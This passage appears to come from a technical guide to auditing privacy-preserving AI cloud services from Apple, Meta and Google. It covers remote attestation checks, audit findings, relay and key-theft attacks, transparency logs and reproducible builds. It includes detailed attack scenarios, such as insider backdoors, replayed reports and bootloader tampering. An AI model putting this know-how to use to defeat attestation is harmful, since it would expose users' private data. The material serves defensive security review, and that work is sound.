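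Google did not dispute the conclusion and responded that it planned to open the attestation evidence to outside experts. At the time of the audit, only Google and auditors it had given internal access could check whether a component had been compromised. Users' one protection against the company as a whole was the relays that Cloudflare and Fastly run. The reviewers thought a court order was the most likely way to make a relay company help Google identify a user.

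Trail of Bits raised a similar objection to Apple's system in 2024. It praised the design but warned that attestation would give users only limited guarantees because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". If Apple wanted to deceive its users, it could certify a key for a server with none of PCC's protections and forge reports, just as someone with a stolen attestation key could.

Apple does not directly address this objection in its later description of the research tools. It points to attestation built on hardware features that cannot be changed and to software that outsiders can inspect, but the keys are still Apple's. Apple answers the objection better for PCC on Google Cloud, where it requires roots of trust from two independent vendors.

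Meta has divided the work among more companies, so it would need help from AMD, Fastly or Cloudflare to carry out some of the most damaging attacks. Bakos Lang and colleagues point out that Fastly and Cloudflare have contracts with Meta, not with WhatsApp's users, who have to rely on the two companies' concern for their reputations. Hess and colleagues objected that the log relied on one honest party. Meta replied that an attack would require two parties to collude, and that future versions would let clients verify log entries cryptographically without trusting any particular company.

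### Bug bounties

An audit covers the software as it was during a few weeks or months. Companies also run bug bounties, which pay outside researchers who report flaws at any time. The rewards listed for different attacks indicate which ones a company most wants to hear about.

Apple offers the largest rewards. It pays up to $1,000,000 for a remote attack that runs any code the attacker chooses with any permissions, and up to $250,000 for one that obtains a user's request data. If the attack requires a privileged position on the network, Apple pays up to $150,000 for obtaining request data and up to $100,000 for running code that the attestation does not cover. It offers $50,000 for accidental disclosure caused by a configuration mistake, and also considers rewards for other serious flaws.

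Meta's bounty guidelines, *WhatsApp Private Processing*, set a maximum reward of $300,000 for running code inside the TEE or escaping from it to the host, and $150,000 for leaking data. Forged or replayed attestations, corrupted public logs and ways to switch on AI features without a user's consent are also eligible. Both maximums are for attacks by outsiders. A flaw that only an insider could use earns at most $50,000, even for running code inside the TEE. The lower reward gives researchers less reason to test Meta's central promise that its own staff cannot read the data, though Meta may regard insider attacks as less likely.

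Meta also admits researchers only by invitation and supplies them with setup guides and "vetted testing artifacts", so it influences both who looks for flaws and what they examine. By contrast, anyone can start work on PCC with Apple's public tools. A lack of reported flaws in either programme wouldn't prove much without some record of how many people had searched and for how long.

Google's position on bounties is less settled. It started a separate bounty programme for AI products in October 2025, a month before NCC Group published its review. Its main targets were Search, the Gemini apps and Workspace products such as Gmail (McDade, 2025, *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*). In its reply to NCC Group, Google said it would expand its bounties to include Private AI Compute, but did not name a date or an amount.

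## Checking an attestation step by step

An attestation protects users only if the client checks every part of it before sending any data. Mistakes in the checking code are easy to miss, because a client that skips a check works normally until someone attacks it. Hess and colleagues found four such mistakes in Private Processing before its launch, numbered TOB-WAPI-7, 8, 9 and 28 in their review. The steps below follow a phone running WhatsApp as it connects to Meta's orchestrator, because Meta has published the checks the phone makes. Services on other chips need equivalent checks, with different keys and field names.

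### Fetching the evidence

Clients usually receive the evidence through TLS, the protocol that encrypts ordinary web traffic. A normal TLS server presents a certificate in which an outside authority confirms that a public key belongs to, for example, a particular web address. In remotely attested TLS (RA-TLS), the CVM creates its own key pair, signs its own certificate and includes the attestation in it. The client then relies on the chipmaker's signature instead of the authority's.

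The phone sends a nonce in its first TLS message. According to Meta's October 2026 white paper, a program in the CVM called the attestation agent then generates a new key pair for this one request. It gathers the nonce, AMD's certificates for the chip and the signatures from the transparency log into a bundle. It passes hashes of the public key and the bundle to AMD's security processor. The processor copies the hashes into a free field of the report, called the report data, and signs the report. The agent puts everything into the certificate and sends it to the phone.

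Dropping the outside authority can let an attacker divert a client to the wrong server. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) describes such an attack on two protocols that drop it. The evidence shows the client what the server is running, but the client still needs to check whose server it is.

The reviewers also found that the connection used TLS 1.2, although Meta's design documents specified TLS 1.3. The code used strong encryption, but nothing prevented a later version of the code from using a weaker kind. Meta now allows only TLS 1.3.

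### Following the signatures to AMD's root

The chip signs its report with AMD's attestation key for that chip, the versioned chip endorsement key (VCEK). AMD certifies the VCEK with an intermediate key, and certifies the intermediate key with its root key. The server sends both certificates, but the phone must already have the root key, because a dishonest server could supply its own. Meta therefore builds AMD's root key into the app, along with AMD's lists of revoked intermediate certificates.

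The phone checks each link in this chain and then uses the VCEK's public key to check the signature on the report. If anyone has changed a single bit of the report, the signature check fails.

Code that follows certificate chains often has mistakes. Anderson and colleagues found one in Google's system, where the front-end server also checks certificates from the phones that connect to it. They called this check "fragile and possibly insecure" but rated the risk as low.

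A valid chain shows that an AMD chip's key signed the report, but not that the key is still secret or that the chip is in Meta's data centre.

### Tying the report to one connection

The phone next has to confirm that the report belongs to this connection. In its simplest form, the binding is:

**report data = H(public key ‖ nonce)**

H is a hash function and ‖ means the two values are joined. The phone takes the public key from the certificate and already knows the nonce, so it can compute the hash itself and compare it with the signed report. Meta's version stores one hash of the public key and another of the bundle that contains the nonce, which serves the same purpose.

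Each input blocks a different attack. If the report covered only the nonce, an attacker could forward the phone's nonce to a genuine CVM, get a fresh report and present it with the attacker's own key. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on physical attacks against TEEs, calls such a binding weak for this reason. If the report covered only the public key, an attacker who stole the matching private key could reuse the old report forever.

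Private Processing had the second problem (TOB-WAPI-7). It used the same certificate and report for any number of connections. In the reviewers' scenario, Meta engineers who cannot access the production servers buy an ordinary AMD processor and run the genuine orchestrator on it. They extract the orchestrator's private key with a memory attack, then place an impostor server in Meta's network that reads every request and passes it on to the real service.

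Physical attacks like this are often unreliable, and some side-channel attacks need millions of signatures to recover a key, but without a nonce, the attacker had to succeed only once, in private and with no time limit. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* describes the result as a "permanent backdoor".

Every report from Meta's servers now includes the random value from the phone's first TLS message, and the phone rejects a report with any other value. The reviewers confirmed this fix in May 2025. They had also suggested certificates valid for about an hour, to limit the use of a stolen key.

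### Relays that survive the nonce

A nonce and a public key don't protect against an attacker who has a copy of the private key behind the certificate. The two sides of a TLS connection encrypt their traffic with a shared secret computed from temporary values, and the private key only signs this exchange. The attacker can therefore agree on a secret with the phone, sign the exchange correctly and show the phone a genuine, fresh report from the CVM. Every check so far succeeds, and the attacker can read the messages.

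*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this outcome an endpoint-substitution relay. The attacker forwards each request to the genuine service, so the user receives the expected answer and has no reason to suspect anything.

*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) analyses seven ways to bind a report during the TLS handshake, the opening exchange of a connection. The researchers used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, and found that none of the seven prevents relays. One of them combines a nonce with the server's public key. In their September 2026 draft, the researchers say that Meta's system remains vulnerable, and Meta's white paper from October still describes this combination.

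According to *CVE-2026-33697*, the public record of the same flaw in a product called Cocos AI, the attacker must first extract the private key that the server uses for the handshake. Meta creates a new key for each request, so the attacker would have to steal a key during every connection, while the phone was waiting for a reply. An attacker with that much access to a CVM could probably read the messages directly.

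The relay is more dangerous in services that keep one key for a long time, as several older designs in Gu and colleagues' comparison do. It is also a danger if an attacker can guess keys without breaking in. The September draft mentions a flaw that could make some AMD Zen 5 processors return poor random numbers while signalling success. Software that relied on those numbers might have created predictable keys.

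The remedy is to include something in the report that depends on the shared secret. Sardar, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*, propose this binding:

**binding value = H(public key ‖ exported value)**

Both ends compute the exported value from the secrets of their TLS connection and a value in the client's request for evidence. An attacker in the middle has one connection to the phone and another to the CVM, with different secrets, so the value in the CVM's report doesn't match the one the phone computes. The attacker can't get a report with the matching value as long as only the measured software can request reports. In this design, attestation happens after the handshake, and the client still checks the server's ordinary certificate.

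Trail of Bits also recommends this type of binding. Sardar is an author of both the critique and the proposed replacement, but other evidence supports the critique. The security conference ESORICS accepted the underlying paper after peer review, and three vendors have published advisories about their own products. In September 2026, one of them, Privasys, moved to attestation after the handshake. The IETF, which develops internet standards, has a working group on attested TLS, but the proposal is still a draft.

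### Catching old firmware that reports a new patch level

AMD regularly fixes flaws in the firmware of its security processor. An attacker who controls an old, flawed version can make it sign false reports, so the phone has to reject firmware below a minimum patch level.

The firmware writes the patch level into the report's ReportedTcb field, and AMD writes it into the certificate for the VCEK. The chip derives a different VCEK for each patch level, and firmware can derive keys only for its own level and lower ones.

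The WhatsApp phone checked only the level in the report, which is the fault described in TOB-WAPI-8. Suppose the phone requires level 9 and an attacker controls a chip with firmware at level 1 (both numbers are invented for this example). The phone would receive the following evidence.

| Evidence | Value | Who determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement in the report | Hash of an approved release | Attacker, through the old firmware |
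| Report data | Hash of the attacker's public key and the phone's nonce | Attacker, through the old firmware |
| Patch level in the report (ReportedTcb) | 9 | Attacker, through the old firmware |
| Patch level in the VCEK certificate | 1 | AMD |

The signature is valid because the old firmware has the level 1 key and the certificate is for that key. The faulty client compares the 9 in the report with its minimum of 9 and connects. A correct client also reads the certificate, finds a 1 and refuses to connect.

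The attacker could send AMD's genuine level 9 certificate for the same chip instead. Both patch levels would then match, but the old firmware cannot derive the level 9 key, so the signature check would fail.

Meta's clients now check the certificate's patch levels for the bootloader, the security processor's operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware and the processor's microcode. Meta's servers do the same check when they connect to each other. The check does not protect against an attacker who has also extracted the keys for later patch levels, as researchers have done on an older generation of AMD chips by disturbing their voltage.

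### Debugging and other policy settings

The host starts each CVM under a guest policy, a set of rules that the chip enforces and includes in the report. The most important rule controls whether debugging is allowed, because debugging lets the host read the CVM's memory. The measurement covers the software but not the policy, so approved software has the same measurement whether debugging is on or off. The client has to check the policy separately.

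The phone running WhatsApp already required debugging to be off, but it did not check several other settings (TOB-WAPI-9). Hess and colleagues recommended the values below. The last column shows the status in August 2025, when they confirmed a partial fix.

| Setting | Recommended | What it guards against | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Off | The host reading the CVM's memory | Yes |
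| Migration agent | Not allowed | Another program moving the CVM to a different machine | Yes |
| Simultaneous multithreading | Off | Leaks between two programs that share a processor core | Yes, through a separate platform policy |
| Ciphertext hiding | On | The host finding patterns in encrypted memory | No |
| Power readings (RAPL) | Off | The host learning secrets from power use | No |
| Memory encryption | 256-bit AES | Weaker protection with shorter keys | No |
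| CXL memory devices | Not allowed | An added device tampering with memory | No |
| Processor sockets | One | Timing attacks that two-processor machines may make easier | No |

The reviewers also wanted the client to confirm that the chip had checked for memory aliasing, a trick in which two addresses point to the same memory. They rated the whole finding informational, partly because many of these settings only make other attacks harder.

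Meta said that its kernel, the core of the operating system, did not yet support the missing settings and that it was working with vendors to add them. A client that demanded a setting the servers don't support would refuse every connection.

### Comparing the measurement with accepted releases

The phone has now verified that the report is genuine, fresh and from a machine in an acceptable state. It then compares the measurement with the releases in the transparency log and rejects anything that has expired or that Meta has withdrawn.

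The phone also checks that the release is the right type of program. Meta gives each type its own section of the log, called a namespace, and the phone accepts only releases from the orchestrator's namespace. Otherwise a model server, which Meta approved for a different job, could answer in the orchestrator's place.

The measurement may not identify the program that handles the data. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes this problem in the company's own system, where each CVM runs many containers (packaged applications). The hardware measures only what is present at launch, so two CVMs started from the same image produce the same measurement even if they later load different applications.

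Meta's service also runs in a container now. The attestation agent checks the container and adds its log signature to the bundle, so the phone has to verify both the bundle and the measurement. While Meta was still designing this setup, Hess and colleagues warned that a malicious application that escaped its container could produce reports with false container measurements.

### Verifying the GPU

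The phone never receives the GPU's report. The CVM attached to the GPU has to check it, and the phone relies on that check because the CVM's measured software includes the code that performs it.

At the time of the review, the CVM switched the GPU to confidential mode but never requested proof of the GPU's identity or state (TOB-WAPI-28). A Meta engineer could have attached a device that imitated a GPU in confidential mode, recorded the data, and passed the work to a real GPU in ordinary mode. The processor's attestation would have remained valid. The reviewers rated the flaw high severity.

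In a complete check, the CVM obtains the GPU's identity certificate, traces it to NVIDIA's root certificate, and confirms that it has not expired and that NVIDIA has not revoked it. The CVM then compares the GPU's measurements with the reference values NVIDIA publishes for each approved version of its firmware and drivers.

Meta fixed the flaw with nvtrust, NVIDIA's open-source attestation software, which now checks the GPUs and the switches between them before the service starts. Meta first built the reference values into the CVM. Its newer design fetches them from NVIDIA in advance and has the host pass them to the CVM at startup. The CVM itself sets which versions of the GPU's basic firmware and the switches it will accept. Because the host may be hostile, a tester should try passing altered or outdated reference values.

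With each request, the phone also sends the current time, its minimum firmware versions and the log keys it trusts. When the orchestrator checks the servers behind it, it compares the phone's time and minimum versions with its own and uses the later time and the higher versions. An orchestrator with outdated firmware minimums therefore cannot weaken the checks for a phone with newer ones.

### Refusing to connect

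If any check fails or never runs, the client must close the connection without sending user data. Implementations often mishandle the case where a check never runs.

Anderson and colleagues found a function that can return success without verifying anything in the open-source library behind Google's Oak Session, the protocol that connects phones to Private AI Compute. The function confirms that each successful attestation result belongs to the current session, but if there are no successful results, it still returns success. The reviewers said this should not happen in normal use, but that a fault elsewhere in the code could trigger it. They recommended that the function return a failure if it has verified nothing.

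The draft on exported authenticators requires attestation to finish before either side sends application data to the party it is checking. It also bans resuming an earlier TLS session and sending data in the first message. Resuming a session changes the secrets behind the exported value, so an honest server's evidence could stop matching it. Data in the first message would be sent before the phone had checked anything.

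### Google's delegated check

In the version that Anderson and colleagues reviewed, a phone using Private AI Compute performed almost none of these steps and relied on two of Google's internal services instead. One of them, Keystore, held the private key that matched the fixed public key in the phone's software, and used it on behalf of other programs.

When a front-end server started, it sent its attestation to Borg Prime, the service that manages all the programs in Google's network. Borg Prime checked that the server was running the right software on genuine hardware and gave it a signed token, valid for a limited time. The server showed the token to Keystore, which then used the private key on the server's behalf. The phone could tell only that the other side had access to that key.

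The servers further inside the system worked similarly. Each created its own key pair, and Borg Prime signed a token for the public key after checking the server's attestation. The servers used these tokens to identify each other. This also depended on an internal authority that distributed the root keys and, because the tokens expired, on Google's time service.

A client can delegate verification and still receive a result it can check. In one model in the exported-authenticators draft, a separate verifier examines the server's evidence and signs the result, which the server passes to the client. The client checks the verifier's signature and confirms that the result belongs to the current connection. In Google's design, the equivalent result went to Keystore, and the phone never received it.

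Google can tighten a rule for every phone at once, which is a practical advantage over Meta, whose minimum firmware versions are part of the app. But Google can relax a rule just as easily, and nothing on the phone would change. A researcher with only a phone can test whether it rejects a server that lacks the private key. Testing the checks for old firmware, debugging or a replayed attestation would require access to Borg Prime and Keystore.

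Anderson and colleagues also found that Oak Session did not record and verify a full protocol transcript, an omission they said "may result in various protocol attacks". A transcript is a record, usually a running hash, of every message the two sides exchange. By comparing transcripts, the two sides can detect whether someone altered, removed or inserted a message. Oak Session's attestation messages are an obvious candidate for this protection because they travel unencrypted, before the handshake that sets up encryption.

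NCC Group rated the risk low and could not determine how easily an attacker could exploit it. Google was designing a fix when the review appeared.

### Open-source verification tools

Researchers do not have to write all of this checking code. NVIDIA's nvtrust verifies GPU reports. Google's Project Oak publishes the Oak Session library, which can set up attested connections in other systems too. The Confidential Containers project maintains Trustee, whose components verify attestations and release secrets to approved software. *TrustMee* (2026), a paper on self-verifying attestation evidence, cites Trustee among existing tools.

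TNG is a gateway that adds RA-TLS to an existing service without changes to the application. In the mode that Gu and colleagues analysed, TNG ties the attestation to the gateway's certificate key, so its security depends on that key staying secret. Their open-source tool, TLSLatch, attests that the temporary value the server contributes to the shared secret came from inside the CVM, and holds back the client's outgoing traffic until the check succeeds. In their tests, small requests took 57 to 66 percent less time than with TNG wrapped around an ordinary TLS connection. They ran the server in a CVM on hardware from the Chinese chipmaker Hygon, so the measurements do not cover AMD or Intel hardware.

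Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues have published ProVerif models for checking the design of a protocol. A researcher can change one parameter to describe a different binding and see whether ProVerif finds a relay attack.

A verifier enforces only the policy it receives. If the policy doesn't forbid debugging, a genuine report from a CVM with debugging on will pass.

### Negative tests for a client

Trail of Bits concluded that negative testing could have caught many of the faults in Private Processing. A negative test gives a program bad input, or connects it to a misbehaving partner, and checks that the program refuses. For an attestation client, the tester starts with a connection that succeeds and then changes one thing at a time, so that the cause of any refusal is clear.

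Real hardware can produce some of the bad evidence, such as a report from a CVM with debugging on. Other bad evidence, such as a report with a false patch level, needs a signature that AMD's chips would not normally make. For these cases, the tester can use a special build of the client that accepts a root key made for the test. The tester should then confirm that the public build of the client rejects that key.

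| What the tester changes | Check that should fail |
|---|---|
| Certificates lead to the tester's own root key | Certificate chain |
| One byte of the report is different | Report signature |
| The report comes from an earlier connection | Nonce |
| A genuine report accompanies a different TLS key | Public key |
| The report has a higher patch level than the VCEK certificate | Match between the two patch levels |
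| Both patch levels match but are too old | Minimum patch level |
| Approved software runs with debugging on | Guest policy |
| The software is absent from the log, expired or withdrawn | Accepted releases |
| A genuine model server answers as the orchestrator | Type of program |
| The GPU's report is missing, false or from revoked hardware | GPU check inside the CVM |
| The server sends no attestation, or an empty list of results | Refusal by default |

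Before passing the client, the tester has to check for an error message and watch the network traffic to confirm that the client sent no user data before it refused and did not silently retry through an ordinary cloud service.

In a relay test, the tester copies the private key out of a test CVM, gives it to a machine in the middle and forwards a fresh report. A client that checks only the nonce and public key will connect, but one that also checks a value derived from the shared secret should refuse.

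## Linking the attested software to code outsiders can inspect

After all its checks, the phone has only a hash of the server's software. Nobody can recover the program from its hash, so a reviewer has to get the program from somewhere else.

The reviewer first looks up the hash in the transparency log to find which release it belongs to. The reviewer then obtains that release's image, the file containing the software the server loads, and computes its measurement. If the measurement matches the attested hash, the reviewer has the right program, but as machine instructions, which are slow to read. If the company also publishes source code, the reviewer can read that instead, then compile it and check that it produces the same image.

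### How a transparency log works

A log could be a plain list that every phone downloads, but a long list would be impractical. Many logs therefore arrange their entries in a hash tree, also known as a Merkle tree. The operator hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash remains, called the root. For a log of four releases:

**root = H( H(h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄) )**

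Here h₁ is the hash of the first entry, and so on. A change to any entry changes the root, which the operator signs.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree. To prove this for the third release, the operator sends h₄ and H(h₁ ‖ h₂). The phone computes h₃ itself, combines it with the two hashes it received, and compares the result with the signed root. The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree. A log of one million entries has 20 levels, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, so a proof contains at most 20 hashes. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof takes up at most 640 bytes, while the hashes of all the entries take up 32 megabytes. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof.

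A consistency proof links two roots that the operator signed at different times. It contains a similar number of hashes and shows that the newer tree still has every entry from the older one, unchanged and in the same order. An operator who deleted a harmful release after using it could not produce such a proof.

Neither proof stops an operator from keeping two logs and showing one to researchers and the other, which contains a harmful release, to a chosen person's phone. Both logs would produce valid proofs. To detect this "split view", people have to compare the roots they received. Some logs rely on witnesses, independent organisations that check each new root against the last one they saw before signing it. If phones accept only roots signed by a witness, an operator needs a dishonest witness to maintain a split view.

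Researchers can use Apple's research tools to verify the consistency of the PCC log. This check confirms that nobody has rewritten the log shown to the researcher, but not that every iPhone receives the same log.

### Meta's dependence on Cloudflare

Cloudflare maintains Meta's log, which Meta calls "a simple log maintained by a third party" in its October 2026 white paper. The log has no hash tree. Cloudflare gives each entry a timestamp and a number, called an epoch, and signs it. The phone checks Cloudflare's signature, so the company that maintains the log is also its only witness.

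In the finding numbered TOB-WAPI-27, Hess and colleagues pointed out that nothing ties one epoch to the next. Cloudflare could give one researcher a certain hash for an epoch and later give someone else a different hash for the same epoch. The two would notice only if they compared their records epoch by epoch. The reviewers suggested a chain:

**digest of epoch n+1 = H(digest of epoch n ‖ new entry)**

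Two people with the same latest digest would then know they had the same history. For the longer term, the reviewers recommended a hash tree.

They rated the finding informational because collusion was out of scope. Meta was still using the simple log in October 2026, more than a year after promising cryptographic verification. Even without collusion, someone who stole Cloudflare's signing key could approve an image that never appears in the public log.

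### Finding every image that phones accept

Researchers also need to know which log entries phones accept. Cloudflare kept several logs for Meta, including test logs, and distinguished them by namespace. Before Private Processing launched, WhatsApp checked the signature on an entry but not its namespace, which was a high-severity flaw (TOB-WAPI-20). A Meta engineer could have put a harmful image in a test log that nobody monitored, and phones would have accepted it. A researcher could have examined every image in the main log without finding it. WhatsApp now includes a list of trusted namespaces. Meta's white paper lists 12 for production, and a complete review has to cover them all.

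Both audits noticed that expiry dates were missing (TOB-WAPI-21), so phones would accept any image Meta had ever logged. After the fix, phones rejected CVM images whose log signature was more than three weeks old. Meta says it releases a new base image about once a week, so only about three versions of each should be valid at a time. It publishes its list of withdrawn images every three hours. A hostile host could withhold the new list, but the signature on the old one expires after 24 hours.

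If an image contains a security fix that is still under embargo, Meta may delay giving it to researchers, typically for up to 90 days, so the image could handle people's chats and expire before any outsider reads it. Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta commit to a maximum delay and, when an embargo prevents release, pay an independent reviewer to examine the changes and publish the result. The prospect of later discovery, which they call "eventual transparency", may deter an attacker, but it doesn't help users whose messages have already leaked.

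### What each company lets outsiders read

| | Program images | Source code | Main obstacle for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, PCC on its own chips | Public | Some security-critical parts, under a limited-use licence | Nobody outside Apple can rebuild the images from source |
| Apple, PCC on Google Cloud | Apple has promised to publish all of them | Open-source host software | In June 2026, Apple had yet to give details of researcher access |
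| Meta, Private Processing | Eligible researchers | Some open-source components | Models and system prompts are private |
| Google, Private AI Compute | Hired auditors | Some open-source libraries, such as Oak Session | Outsiders see only hashes |

Apple publishes the most software for outsiders to inspect. In its 2024 announcement, as quoted by 9to5Mac, it promised to publish the operating system, the applications and "all relevant executables" for every production release. It also promised readable copies of the bootloader and the Secure Enclave's firmware, a first for an Apple platform. The source code Apple has released includes the programs that create and check attestations and the filter that limits what a server can write to its logs.

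Reading Apple's published source code can still mislead a reviewer about what its servers do. Dittmar and colleagues note that Apple's programs come without symbols, the names of functions and variables that make machine code easier to understand. They also found that the live service differs from the source. The published code verifies the signature on a credential that devices send with each request, but when the researchers overwrote that signature with zeros, Apple's servers processed the request anyway. The flaw exposes no user data, and an attacker would still need a second, valid token. But the researchers think that the check exists and is switched off, in which case a reviewer could match the source to the program and still be wrong about what the server does.

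Outsiders can tell from Google's ledger of hashes that a new program exists, but not what it does. The ledger is more useful to a hired auditor, who can check that it lists the program Google supplied. NCC Group noted limits in its coverage of several components, including "T-Log", which appears to be the log behind the ledger.

In a November 2025 technical brief, Google promised to let outside experts inspect attestation evidence from both the phone and the server, so they could confirm that the system contained only approved programs that third parties can examine. There is no public sign that Google had done this by early December 2026, although it could have given some experts access without announcing it. Without that evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the servers run only the programs in the ledger.

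The open-source host software that Patil and Lagar-Cavilla describe for PCC on Google Cloud helps a reviewer only if the machines can prove they are running it. According to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026), Apple's security chief Ivan Krstić said in a keynote that attestation covers the host and the virtual machines. Apple has also promised researchers access to live PCC machines in a special research mode.

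### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anyone can compile the same source code and get a bit-for-bit identical file. Ordinary builds are rarely reproducible, because compilers may insert the current time, the name of the folder that holds the source code, or random identifiers, and any of these changes the file's hash.

Without a reproducible build, a reviewer who has read all the source code doesn't know whether the running program was built from it. The alternative is to search the machine code directly. Meta's CVM image contained a whole Linux system, made up of public packages and Meta's own compiled programs. Hess and colleagues warned that changing one instruction in one program could create a backdoor.

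Their high-severity finding TOB-WAPI-18 describes how such a change could get in. Meta's developers compiled the CVM's bootloader by hand and kept it in internal storage. The bootloader checks the hash of the software it starts. In the reviewers' scenario, an engineer replaces it with a version that compares only the first 4 bytes of that hash instead of all 32. The new bootloader passes every normal test, and its measurement enters the public log with a legitimate update. The engineer then needs malicious software whose hash starts with the same 4 bytes, which takes about four billion attempts, a manageable number for a computer. The phone connects because the measurement is approved. The reviewers thought it highly unlikely that anyone, including Meta's own security engineers, would ever discover the change.

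Meta now builds these components automatically from recorded source code, or checks them against recorded hashes, and has moved more of the system to open-source software. These measures make it harder for a lone engineer to alter the software unnoticed. They help outsiders less, because the images were still not fully reproducible when the reviewers checked the fixes.

Meta and Apple are typical in this respect. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) examined 115 projects that use TEEs and could reproduce only 10, or 9 percent. Of the rest, 88 failed because they did not provide both source code and a reference measurement or program to compare with. Of the 27 that did, seven were reproducible from public instructions and three more with help from the developers. Most of the projects used SGX, an older Intel technology that protects single programs, so the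 figures reflect the field's habits more than they reflect AI services. One of the failures was a Phala project for SGX, not the company's private inference service.

The obstacles to reproducing releases were often mundane. A rebuilt copy of CCF, a Microsoft framework, matched the official release once the developers revealed the folder path they had used. Another project's instructions named one version of Linux, but the developers had built the release on a different one. A few projects had made reproduction impossible by design. The SGX version of Secret Network, a blockchain platform, included a signature made with a secret key, so outsiders could not recreate the file.

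Tools that fix the exact version of every component seem to help. Outside academia, three of the seven projects that used such tools were reproducible, compared with three of the 57 with no identifiable build system. These numbers are small, but the study's interviews also suggest that the problem is mostly one of priorities. Of the 12 developers Wilde and colleagues interviewed, 10 said they did not prioritise reproducibility or did not consider it at all.

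### Private models and prompts

Even a perfectly reproducible image would leave out Meta's model weights and system prompts. Meta submits hashes of both to the log, so a firm that sees the files under a confidentiality agreement can confirm that they match the logged hashes. Everyone else can tell that a prompt has changed, but not what changed in it.

Hess and colleagues found that Meta's hashes did not cover file names (TOB-WAPI-19). Meta hashed the contents of each file in a folder, then hashed those results together. An engineer could add a harmful file that the server appeared not to use, wait for reviewers to ignore it, and later rename the files so that the server loaded it as the model, all without changing the overall hash. Hess and colleagues recommended packing each folder, including the file names, into a single archive and hashing that.

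The review's summary lists this finding as resolved, but its detailed account of the fixes lists it as unresolved and includes a reply from Meta. Meta argued that the private files cannot execute code, and it has stopped using the file format that made code execution possible. This addresses the worst version of the attack but does not rule out swapping one prompt for another.

The CVM was also supposed to check these files against the log before starting its main service (TOB-WAPI-23). When the reviewers altered a file, the check failed and printed an error, but the service started anyway, and a user would have had no way to know. The configuration required the check to run first but didn't require it to pass. Meta added that requirement, and in a later test the failed check kept the service from starting.

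Outsiders may be able to test a model without seeing its weights. Google DeepMind (2026) describes "double-blind" evaluations, in which a secret Gemini model answers an outside group's test questions inside a TEE, and neither side sees the other's material. Independent researchers could test Meta's model in a similar way, provided that the TEE also confirmed that the model's hash matched the one in the log. The tests would show how the model responds to those questions, but could easily miss behaviour that only a rare input triggers.

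### Which program runs, and what it does

*The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) asks what this checking establishes. Its example is Apple Reference Image, a system for proving that a photograph is genuine. The camera's sensor signs the raw image, and the phone sends it to PCC, which verifies the signature and turns the raw data into a signed JPEG. Apple says nobody, including Apple, can see the photograph, but the program on the server has to read every pixel.

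The attestation and log checks do not show that this program deletes the photograph or avoids learning from it. Haldar, Chandra and Franz made this point in a 2004 paper, arguing that cryptography "is good at certifying entities" but "not suitable for certifying behavior" (quoted in Husain and Nguyen).

To demonstrate the gap, the researchers wrote two server programs and listed both in a simulated log. One processed photographs and kept nothing. The other did the same but also ran one step of model training on a 64-by-64-pixel copy of each photograph and stored part of the gradient, the numbers that determine how to adjust a model's weights. Across 27 photographs, both programs passed the client's checks and returned identical JPEGs. When they removed the second program from the log, the client rejected it, which showed that the check worked.

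The stored numbers were enough to recover the small copy almost perfectly. In the simple network they used, the gradient for one neuron's weights is the input x multiplied by a single number, the gradient of that neuron's bias (a constant the neuron adds to its result):

**weight gradient = bias gradient × x**

Dividing one by the other recovers the picture. The gradient took up about 48 kilobytes, the size of 64 × 64 pixels in three colours at 4 bytes per value. The program had in effect saved a copy of the picture in another form. Larger networks, or gradients that combine many photographs, might not allow such an exact recovery.

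The argument is sound, but the experiment adds little to it, because the result follows from approving both programs. The simulation also leaves out public inspection, on which PCC's design depends. Apple publishes the software images in its log, and a researcher who read the second program's image could find the code that saves the gradient. Husain and Nguyen do not claim that Apple trains on these photographs, and they did not test Apple's servers. Their criticism is strongest where inspection is hardest: during the delay before Apple publishes an image, in machine code that nobody can match to source, and in model weights, whose behaviour no one can work out by reading them.

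They recommend that Apple adopt an explicit policy against learning from the images, block unnecessary storage and outgoing connections, disclose what it keeps, and have independent reviewers check the program's behaviour and permissions. A written policy alone would still require users to trust Apple. They also discuss zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that someone followed an approved procedure without revealing the data. A proof produced by the server would not be enough, though, because the server could process a photograph correctly and still keep a copy.

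Blocking storage and outgoing connections is the most useful of these proposals. A reviewer would only need to confirm that the measured operating system stops a program from saving or sending its results, without having to understand everything the program computes. However, some channels have to stay open, and a program could still hide data in its answers or in the performance figures it reports.

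## Running the server image and attacking its boot process

A reviewer can learn from reading a server image that the operating system is supposed to stop a program from saving or sending data. To check that it does, the reviewer has to run the image and try to make the program do either. The boot process deserves the closest attention because a server that is starting up still accepts files and settings from outside, and some of its protections are not running yet.

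### Apple's server operating system

A Private Cloud Compute (PCC) server has no remote shell or debugger, and it cannot switch on Developer Mode, which lets developers run and debug their own apps on an iPhone.

A program can run on a PCC server only if it belongs to a trust cache, a list of approved code. Apple signs the list and approves it for one particular server, and the Secure Enclave loads it so that it can't be changed later. Programs also can't create memory that holds new executable code, which prevents them from generating code as they run, as web browsers do to speed up pages. The model's files have the same integrity protection as the system files on a Mac.

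Attackers can also misuse a program that Apple has approved, for example by overwriting an address in memory so that the program jumps to the wrong place. Apple's chips attach a cryptographic tag to such addresses and check it before use, a technique called pointer authentication. Sandboxes limit which files and services a program can reach, so an attacker who takes over one program has trouble taking over another.

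A confidential virtual machine (CVM) usually runs a trimmed version of Linux. Meta uses a custom build of CentOS. Phala's dstack, an open-source system for running applications in CVMs, has a production image without shells, remote login or most debugging tools, and a separate developer image that includes them. When dstack mounts its main file system, it checks the contents against a hash that the measurement covers.

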